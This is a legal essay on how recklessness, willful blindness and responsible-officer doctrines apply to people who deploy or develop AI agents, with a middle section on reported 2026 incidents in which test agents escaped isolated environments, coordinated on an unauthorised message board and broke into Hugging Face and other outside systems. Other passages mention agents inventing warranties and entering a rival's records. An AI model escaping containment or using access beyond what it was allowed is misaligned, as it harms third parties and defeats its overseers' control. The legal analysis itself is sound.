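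English law used to treat people as reckless, for some offences, if they gave no thought to an obvious risk. *R v G* (2003) concerned two boys, aged 11 and 12, who set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out on the concrete. It spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted them of arson under the old rule, but the House of Lords quashed the convictions. Lord Bingham held that a defendant is reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him. He said that failing to see a risk might show "stupidity or lack of imagination", but that neither should expose anyone to conviction for a serious crime.

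The US Supreme Court chose a similar test in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a civil case. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman in federal custody, alleged that another prisoner had beaten and raped her after officials placed her in the general population of a men's penitentiary. The court held that prison officials are liable for deliberate indifference only if they knew of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregarded it. They must have actually inferred the risk, not merely known facts from which they could have inferred it.

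The court softened this test in ways that would help someone suing a deployer. If a risk was obvious, jurors may conclude that an official knew of it. An official who knew that prisoners were in danger cannot escape liability by saying that he didn't know who would attack whom. But officials who responded reasonably to the risk are not liable, even if the harm happened.

### Obvious risks

Some civil rules also count a risk that the defendant never noticed. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court described recklessness in civil law as running an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to tell customers when a credit report leads to worse terms. Safeco had not told new customers, and it argued that a first price cannot be an increase. The court thought this reading was wrong but not unreasonable,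 so Safeco had not been reckless.

Defendants in other fields then cited *Safeco* in their defence. Whistleblowers sued the supermarket chain SuperValu under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money and defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard of the truth. They alleged that SuperValu had overcharged government health programmes by reporting its full retail drug prices as its "usual and customary" prices, when many customers paid less. A lower court ruled for SuperValu because a reasonable company could have read that phrase as SuperValu's lawyers did. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that liability depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claims and that a reasonable interpretation thought up afterwards is no defence. The Supreme Court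 left open whether missing an obvious risk could also count as reckless disregard under the Act.

*SuperValu* applies directly to a clinic that lets an AI agent prepare its Medicare bills. Suppose the manager suspects that the agent is billing for treatments nobody received, and submits the bills anyway. An expert may later testify that many sensible managers trusted the same software, but under *SuperValu* the test is what this manager believed.

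### Three ways to launch the camera agent

Suppose the camera firm's owner tests the agent on forty made-up conversations and it invents a warranty in two of them. The owner switches approvals off anyway and opens for business. The owner is reckless if the risk was unjustified, but not willfully blind, because a 5% chance is well short of a high probability and the owner did nothing to avoid learning more.

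A more trusting owner, who never tests the agent or wonders what it might write, is negligent but not reckless under the Model Penal Code or *R v G*. Under *Safeco*'s wording, the same owner could be reckless if a court thought it obvious that a sales agent might make things up.

The owner from the previous section, who read three emails about warranties and then set a filter to delete any more, could be willfully blind. This owner is usually reckless too, since anyone who thinks a harm is probably happening is aware of a risk of it. Recklessness is easier to prove because it requires neither a high probability of harm nor an effort to stay ignorant. Prosecutors need willful blindness mainly where a statute requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly" and recklessness is not enough.

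### Judging the launch

Recklessness can apply to the decision to deploy an agent because the Code's definition covers risks that an element of the offense "will result" from the defendant's conduct. It doesn't require proof that a false statement already existed, or that the owner was practically certain there would be one. The evidence is also likely to be better, because test results, complaints and the dates of changed settings can show what owners knew about the agent when they let it run, even if they may truthfully say they never saw a particular message.

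Recklessness also avoids much of the difficulty with statistical knowledge, where the owner is sure that the agent will mislead somebody but cannot say whom. The officials in *Farmer* did not need to know which prisoner was in danger. Similarly, a court could treat the launch as a single act that exposed all the buyers to a risk, and ask whether the owner was justified in taking it. The owner could reply that the risk to each buyer was too small to be substantial. Under the Code, however, no fixed percentage makes a risk substantial, because the answer depends partly on how serious the harm is and why the person took the risk.

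English fraud law comes close to this standard. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person who dishonestly makes a false statement for gain can be guilty if he knows it is, or might be, untrue. The owner who saw two invented warranties in forty conversations knew some of the agent's promises might be untrue. A court would still have to treat the agent's message as the owner's statement, and prosecutors would have to prove dishonesty.

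### Unnoticed and justified risks

Like the boys in *R v G*, a deployer who honestly never thought of the risk was not reckless. This will be a common defence, and it favours deployers who skipped a trial run of the agent over those who did one. Jurors can reject the defence where the risk was obvious, but only if they are convinced that the deployer actually saw the risk.

Criminal law already makes one large exception to the rule that a reckless defendant must have been aware of the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who was too drunk to notice a risk is treated as having noticed it if he would have done so when sober. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to deployers who failed to test an agent, because they too caused their own ignorance. The comparison is a bit harsh, though, because everyone knows that drink impairs judgment, whereas a shopkeeper who deploys an agent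 may not know that it needs testing or how to test it.

Some deployers are right to take a known risk. A surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient is not reckless if the patient has no other hope. But the benefits of a whole project do not justify leaving out an easy precaution that removes most of the danger. The camera owner could argue that buyers are better off with the agent because it lies in one conversation in a thousand, while the firm's old salesman lied in one in a hundred. That would be a good answer if the only choice were between the two, but the owner could also have run the agent and held back its messages about warranties.

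It can also be hard to say which risk the deployer must have foreseen. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the coins, and the escaping gas partly suffocated a woman next door. He knew that he was stealing, but the appeal court quashed his conviction for endangering her life because the jury had not been asked whether he foresaw that kind of harm. On the same reasoning, knowing that an agent invents warranties does not make its owner reckless about the agent breaking into a rival's computer. The owner probably has to be aware that this agent, with these permissions, might enter computers without authorization. Knowing that "AI agents make mistakes" is too general, but the law does not require the owner to know which computer the agent will enter.

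### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own. According to the law firm DWT, they had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing advanced models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, since it had built the models and was running them for its own research.

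Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that some of the models had been told their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In a September assessment, Anthropic said the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The legal test for recklessness, however, applies to people. If the staff honestly believed that the test was cut off from the internet, they may have been negligent in setting it up, but they did not consciously disregard the risk of a break-in.

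The case against OpenAI looks stronger because there seem to have been warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the events alleged in a lawsuit over the incident. OpenAI was running the tests without some of the safeguards that stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and a month later they took control of an internal software tool. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 10 and 11 July.

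The argument about recklessness should therefore focus mostly on 7 July. If the people who resumed the tests knew that agents had already escaped, they were much like the camera owner who sees invented warranties in a trial and launches anyway. If they thought that taking the tool offline had fixed the problem, they may have been only careless. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. An obvious risk could be enough for recklessness under *Safeco*'s civil test, but under *Farmer* it would only be evidence that somebody at OpenAI had noticed the risk.

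In a large company, the person who saw the warning may not be the person who restarted the test. An American appeals court held in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) that a company's knowledge is the sum of its employees' knowledge. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining what several innocent employees knew. Recklessness is hard to establish this way because it means seeing a risk and deciding to take it. An employee who restarted the test without hearing about the earlier escape did not decide to risk another one.

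OpenAI could also try to justify the risk. Developers need to find out how well a model can hack before they release it, and a model with all its safeguards on may not reveal this. That is a good reason to run such tests, but a much weaker reason to run them without watching closely enough to notice a break-in. By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

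### Intentional access

Even a reckless company may have committed no federal hacking offence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does mention recklessness, but only in connection with damage that follows an intentional entry. Its main provisions on entering computers and damaging them work as follows:

| Offence | State of mind about the entry | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | None |
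| Causing damage by sending code or commands | No entry required, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
| Recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional | None |

Private plaintiffs face the same obstacle, because they can sue under the statute only if the defendant has violated it. English law is similar. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access or act was unauthorised, and recklessness matters only to whether the act would impair a computer.

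Techdirt recalls the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-spreading program that disabled many of the computers then on the internet. Morris had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute required only that he intend the access. The precedent seems to fit OpenAI less well. Although its agents also acted without further orders, Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a prosecutor in California also cannot treat the agents as the offenders.

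Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). He is right about how serious the conduct was. But the replacement also adds the intent that prosecutors lack, because an employee can intend to break in, and American law can attribute that intent to the company.

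Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

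Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks there is more room for a charge. He argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they might. He told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

Kajunju's argument works well for recklessness and less well for the statute as it stands. Repeated break-ins make it hard for a company running hacking tests to deny that it knew of the risk, but they don't show that it intended the next break-in or knew that one was taking place. Some deployers also had less warning than others. Someone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta who sets up another hacking test can hardly claim to be surprised by a break-in. A camera shop owner may have read about the same incidents and reasonably thought that they had little to do with an agent that answers emails.

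### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as making the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. "Operator" here means roughly what "deployer" means elsewhere.

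葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking, and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

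Accounts differ on what mental state the bill would require. Shortly before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to 葉, an operator would be liable for knowing that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss. If the operator's own recklessness is enough, the bill would reach a company that resumed a test despite a known risk of escape. If the operator must know that the agent will cause damage, the bill would add little, because most deployers could give the same answer as they do now.

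The standard for developers on 葉's account amounts to negligence, since a developer who "should have known" may not have known. Legislatures seldom punish ordinary negligence with prison. Almost any agent that can write software can also do some hacking, so the capability condition would nearly always be met. Whether a developer goes to prison could then depend on which safeguards a jury thought were reasonable, in a field where the best-funded companies have failed to contain their own agents. This objection is stronger against the criminal penalties than the civil ones, because negligence has long been an ordinary basis for damages.

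The camera firm's agent, which was told to research prices and logged into a rival's records, shows how the rules for deployers and developers would combine. The owner did not know the agent might do this and so was not reckless. The developer might well have known, and would have to defend its safeguards. That division of responsibility seems sensible, although the owner would not be liable under the bill even if an hour of testing would have revealed the danger.

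The political objections are broader. Roll Call reported that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. Senator Rick Scott repeatedly raised the need to compete, and Senator Joni Ernst said the country must continue to innovate. The day before the hearing, the White House had announced a set of safety commitments signed by AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding". Ohm, by contrast, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would make the argument about recklessness unnecessary. A separate House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

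### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by then. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. LASST seeks court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

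LASST relies on California's AB 316, which should prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. To show knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If LASST can prove this, it has good evidence of recklessness. But a court would have to stretch the word "knowingly" to cover a break-in that nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed.

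LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as an injury in a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, so this part of the claim is more plausible than it may seem.

The state's own suit, filed on 16 November, depends less on anyone's state of mind. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its testing. Stanciuc reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI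 replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Bonta said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight". He alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger but not that it knew of the break-in, so his accusation amounts to recklessness despite the word "knowingly". Recklessness may be enough for his purposes. When California counties sued paint makers for creating a public nuisance with lead paint, an appeals court in 2017 relied on evidence that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes. The counties did not have to prove that the companies knew which children would be poisoned.

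The state also says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Recklessness depends on how many of those incidents OpenAI knew about before it resumed the tests on 7 July. Any that it discovered only in a later investigation would be evidence that it knew the risk in subsequent tests, but not when it resumed these. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI has presumably not released the records that would show what its staff knew in early July.

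## Responsible corporate officers: liability for failing to prevent

Showing that OpenAI was reckless requires evidence of what its staff knew in early July 2026. For a small group of offences, American prosecutors can convict an executive without such evidence. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive who had the power to prevent or correct a violation and did not is guilty, even if nobody can prove they knew about it.

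The doctrine grew out of cases about mislabelled drugs and rats in food warehouses. Officers cannot defend themselves by saying that they did not order the violation or did not know about it. They can argue that they could not have stopped it, which is a formal defence with its own case law. But the doctrine covers very little of what AI agents do at present.

### Dotterweich, Park and DeCoster

Joseph Dotterweich ran the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them. Some of its digitalis, a heart medicine, was substandard and mislabelled. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). It held that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 did not require "awareness of some wrongdoing", and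 that everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. The majority reasoned that customers cannot test their own medicine, while people in the trade can at least find out what the rules are. It refused to define who has a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal. There was no evidence that Dotterweich knew of the shipments, and Murphy thought only a clear statement from Congress could make him a criminal because of his job. *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich* adds that the government kept the question of personal fault from the jury and then hinted at moral fault in its appeal briefs. The punishment was mild. The judge fined Dotterweich $500 on each of three counts, suspended payment on two and put him on probation, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding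 of digitalis tablets*.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse too. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and still found contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

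In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The majority said the Act requires responsible officers to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place that will prevent them. Park's title alone was not enough to convict him, but the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his way of delegating sanitation did not work, and many of the same people were in charge in Baltimore.

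Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed that an officer who fails to take proper care can be guilty, but he objected that the jurors were never told this. The trial judge had asked them whether Park had "a responsible relation to the situation". Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to convict Park if they thought he was guilty. He also warned that courts could later use a ruling from a case with such a light penalty to send somebody to prison.

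In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill from eggs contaminated with salmonella. Investigators traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company that Jack DeCoster owned and his son Peter helped to run. They found rodents, broken traps and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Tests of the barns and hens had been positive since 2006, but before July 2010 the company had tested its eggs only once. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and prosecutors accepted that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs on sale were contaminated. The judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

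In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms by two votes to one. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, said that no precedent allowed imprisonment without some guilty state of mind and that Park had paid $250 in all. The company also had no legal duty to test its eggs until July 2010. The majority answered that the DeCosters were going to prison for their own neglect, not for their employees' acts. Judge Raymond Gruender, whose vote decided the case, wrote separately that *Park* requires proof of negligence.

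Beam's objection is strong against convicting people because of their titles, but it seems weak for these two defendants. They did not know that particular eggs were contaminated, but they had four years of bad test results. An owner who has seen an agent invent warranties but does not know which customer heard the latest one is in much the same position.

### What prosecutors have to prove

A conviction requires a public-welfare offence, a regulatory crime created to protect people from dangers they cannot guard against themselves and that needs no guilty state of mind. The defendant's position in the company must have given them the responsibility and the power to prevent or correct the violation, and they must have failed to do so. After *DeCoster*, a prosecutor who wants a prison sentence would be wise to prove negligence as well.

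This liability does not require anyone else to have had a guilty mind. That matters for AI agents because many other rules fail when software performs the act. In *Park*, rats contaminated the food, and the Supreme Court did not need to find that anyone intended the contamination.

Suppose a company that sells herbal supplements lets an agent write the labels, and the agent adds a false claim that the tablets cure diabetes. The claim makes the product "misbranded" under the Act, and shipping it to another state is an offence. The head of the company is guilty if she had the power to have the labels checked and neglected to use it, even if she never asked for the claim and was unaware of it when the agent wrote it.

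### The defence that prevention was impossible

The Supreme Court said in *Park* that the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". An officer who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence of it. Prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

Minoru Hata, who ran a food company in Hawaii, raised impossibility as a defence. Birds were flying into the company's warehouse on Maui and eating the rice. The company had known about them since August 1971 and had tried various devices to keep them out. When inspectors came in May and June 1972, it was planning a large wire cage, which Hata said he could not have built by then because the materials had not arrived from the mainland. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Company* (1976), the Ninth Circuit held that the jury did not need to hear about impossibility.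 Wire cages were not new, and the company had not seriously considered one until the spring of 1972. The judges looked at the whole period in which Hata could have acted, not just the days of the inspections.

*United States v. Starr* (1976) concerned Dean Starr, an officer of a food company whose warehouse filled with mice after someone ploughed the field next door. The company ordered the janitor to clean up, but he did not, and Starr's lawyer suggested that he was sabotaging the company. Starr never checked on him in the month before the inspector came back. The court upheld a fine of $200 on each count and said that an officer must "anticipate and counteract the shortcomings" of the people who do the work. An executive who instructs an agent to "make no medical claims" and then goes a month without checking its labels has done about as much as Starr did.

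Courts disagree about what "impossible" means. In *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co.* (1980), a federal judge in Massachusetts set out two readings. Under the first, the defense depends only on the officer's authority within the company, so it would protect a sales manager who had no say over the warehouse. The second protects any officer who took "extraordinary care" and still could not prevent the violation. The judge chose the second, partly because repeat offenders face severe penalties. Government lawyers in Hata's case had argued for a much harsher reading, under which officers are powerless only if they could not have prevented the violation even by suspending the operation. The Ninth Circuit did not decide the point.

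The government's version would leave deployers with almost no defence, since nearly all of them could have done without the agent. Under the extraordinary-care reading, the head of the supplement company might escape conviction if a pharmacist had checked every label and one hard-to-spot error got through. This reading seems better, because the Supreme Court's phrase "foresight and vigilance" describes a kind of care, and the exception for impossible tasks would mean very little if closing the business always counted as possible. But care will sometimes require switching the agent off, for example when it keeps making medical claims after every attempt to correct it.

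The size of a business is a poor excuse under any of these readings. The Supreme Court remarked in *Park* that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. Similarly, an executive who cannot read everything an agent writes may still be able to read the twenty labels it produces in a month.

### Choosing an agent that nobody can stop

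Now suppose that the head of the supplement company chose software with no approval setting and no way to interrupt a task. When the false label goes out, she has no way to stop it. Hata's case suggests that she would still lose, but he had merely been slow to act, whereas she gave up a power she could have kept.

Criminal lawyers call the argument against her "prior fault". It holds that people may not use an incapacity as an excuse if they are to blame for creating it. New York's highest court accepted a version of this argument in *People v. Decina* (1956), a real case similar to the philosophers' example of the driver with epilepsy. Decina knew he was subject to seizures, had one at the wheel and killed four children. The court allowed a charge of criminal negligence.

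Applied to a deployer, the argument has six premises:

1. When the harm happened, the deployer could not prevent it.
2. Earlier, the deployer could have kept the power to prevent it, by choosing other software, leaving approvals on or not using an agent.
3. The deployer knew, or should have known, that giving up this power made harm of this kind more likely.
4. The deployer had no good enough reason for giving it up.
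5. A deployer who had kept the power would have prevented the harm.
6. People may not excuse themselves by an incapacity that they are to blame for creating.

It follows that the deployer may not plead impossibility.

The first premise grants the deployer's defence. It is usually easy to show that the deployer once had a choice, because hardly anyone is forced to run an agent. An executive who inherits one from a predecessor can fairly object that they did not choose it, but only for a short time. Park had inherited Acme's sanitation system, and the prosecutor reminded the jury that, by Park's own account, any change to it was his responsibility. Holding a president responsible on that basis is reasonable after a year in the job but harsh after a week.

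Foresight is harder to establish. Decina knew about his seizures when he chose to drive. Somebody who buys label-writing software should expect false labels, but may have no reason to expect the software to break into a competitor's computer, in which case the argument fails for the break-in.

Most of the disagreement will be about whether the deployer had a good reason to give up control. People often do have one. A car's airbag inflates without the driver's approval because it would be useless if it had to wait. Matthias made a similar point about machines that work too fast for a human to correct. Choosing an agent that nobody can interrupt is therefore not wrong in itself. Whether the choice is justified depends on what the deployer gained, what was at stake, and whether a less burdensome precaution was available. An agent that blocks fraudulent card payments in a fraction of a second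 could pass this test, but one that writes labels could not, because labels are not urgent.

The fifth premise fails whenever human control would have made no difference, as may have been the case with the deleted database at PocketOS.

The most serious objection in principle is to the sixth premise, because someone can be at fault for losing control without being at fault for everything that follows. A driver who forgets his epilepsy medicine and kills someone during a seizure is not a murderer. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), the American criminal law scholar Paul Robinson proposed letting defendants keep their excuse for the later conduct but prosecuting them for the earlier conduct, based on their state of mind at that earlier time. The Model Penal Code treats emergencies similarly. Someone who carelessly creates an emergency and then breaks the law to deal with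 it loses the defence of necessity, but only against charges for which carelessness is enough.

On this view, an executive who carelessly bought an agent that she could not stop might be guilty of an offence of negligence but not of fraud. That restriction does not hinder prosecutors under the responsible officer doctrine, which requires negligence at most, but it would seriously hinder them in using prior fault to supply a missing element of a hacking or fraud charge.

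### Few statutes, few cases and small fines

In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine does not help the camera buyers. Food and drug law does not cover cameras, and deceiving a customer about a warranty is a federal crime only if somebody intended to defraud. OpenAI's executives presumably had the power to keep the July tests off the internet, but the federal anti-hacking statute requires intentional access, so that power alone would not make them liable under it. A few other statutes do use the doctrine, including the Clean Water Act, which expressly lists responsible corporate officers among the people who can be punished.

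Judges could in theory extend the doctrine to AI agents, since people who deal with an agent are often as helpless as people who buy medicine. They probably won't, so a legislature would have to create the new offence. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be convicted of possessing an unregistered machine gun without proof that he knew his rifle could fire automatically. The Court required this proof even though machine guns are at least as dangerous as most software. Petrin, in *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* (2012), also treats the doctrine as one that courts should confine.

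The doctrine also depends on a person's position in a company. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh held no office that carried a duty to supervise it. A sole trader who sells mislabelled tablets can be liable without holding such an office, because the Act applies directly to whoever ships them. But the doctrine does not apply to private individuals whose agents do harm outside such statutes.

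Prosecutors have not used the doctrine much, even where it applies. FDLI's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* describes such cases as rare in the three decades after *Park*, and Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years* counts only eighteen American prosecutions for food crimes of every kind over four decades. The sentences have mostly been light. Barry Engel was president of a Brooklyn spice company where inspectors repeatedly found rodents between 1972 and 1979. He received two years' probation and a $10,000 fine after his impossibility defence failed, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Gel Spice Company* (1985).

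But the consequences for an executive can be heavier than the formal sentence suggests. Three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers in 2007. They received probation, but they paid $34.5 million between them and the government barred them from federal health programmes for twelve years. An appeals court later ruled that officials had not properly explained the length of the ban.

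Federal policy has since turned against offences of this type. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement first. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) notes that the order does not change the underlying law, but predicts that it will have more effect because the Justice Department is disbanding the branch that brought many of these cases. The order defines its subject as crimes under federal regulations, whereas the offences in *Dotterweich* and *Park* are in the statute itself. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) says the order may still be particularly significant for FDA-regulated companies.

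### Neglect and reasonable steps in Britain

British statutes often reach company officers through a standard clause. Under a typical one, section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director or manager is also guilty of a company's offence if it was committed with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Consent means knowing what is going on and agreeing to it, and connivance roughly means turning a blind eye. On neglect, the Court of Appeal held in *R v P Ltd* (2007) that an officer who did not know the facts can still be guilty if the circumstances should have prompted them to ask questions.

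In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker died when his dumper truck tipped over. Lord Hope said that a court can readily infer an officer's neglect if the danger arose from something under the officer's own direction or control, but may need more proof if the officer works far from the scene. A small firm's owner who personally sets up an agent is in the first situation, even if the agent then runs on its own.

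Clauses like this appear in far more statutes than the American doctrine does, and one of them covers the camera firm. Under consumer protection regulations of 2008, which Parliament has since replaced with similar offences, a trader who misleads consumers into buying something can be guilty without knowing that the information was false. The trader has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, but a company that never tested its sales agent could hardly prove that. If the company committed the offence because of its director's neglect, the director is guilty too. But Parliament made officers liable for a company's fraud only if they consented to it or connived in it, so an owner who only failed to check what the agent was doing would not be guilty of fraud.

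Financial firms face a stricter version under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise a manager who did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament at first required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator in May 2016, two months after the regime began.

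A 2023 case shows how this might work for AI agents. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. A regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Among other failings, he had relied on the main supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure the bank checked that assurance properly. A manager who deploys an agent because its developer says it is safe would face the same criticism. The penalty was a fine, not a conviction, so it is easier to impose on someone who was only careless.

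Britain has also made it easier to convict the company itself. Previously, a company was guilty of most serious crimes only if somebody at the very top had the guilty state of mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the supermarket escaped conviction over a misleading price because the person at fault was a shop manager. Since 2023 a company has been guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority, and a government bill introduced in 2025 sought to extend this to all offences. The change does little about AI agents because it still depends on a manager's guilt. If an agent invents a warranty and no manager knew, there may be no guilty manager whose crime can be attributed to the company.

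### A responsible person for each system

Abbott and Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consider cases in which a machine does something that would be a crime for a human and no identifiable person is culpable. One of their examples is a program that buys supplies for student rooms and learns from its users to treat Ecstasy as a necessity. They argue that the law could coherently punish the program, but that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with these cases with fewer drawbacks. One such change is to designate a person for each AI system who would be held responsible for what it does when nobody else is.

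If having to "answer for" the system makes the designated person guilty whenever it does something criminal, companies will look for someone like Philip Croshaw, who lent his name to more than a thousand companies for a fee. The state would then punish people who had no power over the system, which goes further than the Supreme Court allowed in *Park*.

The proposal is much better if the designated person is guilty only of failing to take reasonable precautions, and if the law requires that this person be able to change the agent's permissions, read its records and shut it down. It then resembles *Park*, except that everyone knows in advance who is responsible. Naming the person in advance would also answer part of Stewart's complaint, because jurors would no longer have to decide for themselves who had "a responsible relation" to the harm. The student-room case might still end with nobody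 guilty, if the designated person had been careful. That seems right for a criminal rule, and it is a reason to compensate victims by other means.

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes putting the duty on the company instead. He starts from a British offence under which a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The offence does not cover AI agents because they are not persons. Under Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company would then have to prove that it took reasonable precautions. In *Park*, by contrast, an officer only has to produce some evidence of powerlessness, and the burden of proof stays with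 the prosecution.

Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense where it holds all the records, as OpenAI does. This is also easier to justify for a company than for an individual, who could go to prison because the evidence was evenly balanced. The Hawley–Murphy bill does expose executives to prison, under a standard for developers that amounts to negligence.

Slabe's offence applies only to companies that both develop and deploy a system, so it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the camera firm. Congress could extend it to deployers by changing "and" to "or". A shopkeeper who bought the software because the developer said it was ready to use would then have to prove to a criminal court that an afternoon of testing was enough, which is a heavy burden. A high threshold of harm would keep most shopkeepers out of court, but it would also leave buyers of overpriced cameras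 no better off.

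## How each rule changes the amount of supervision

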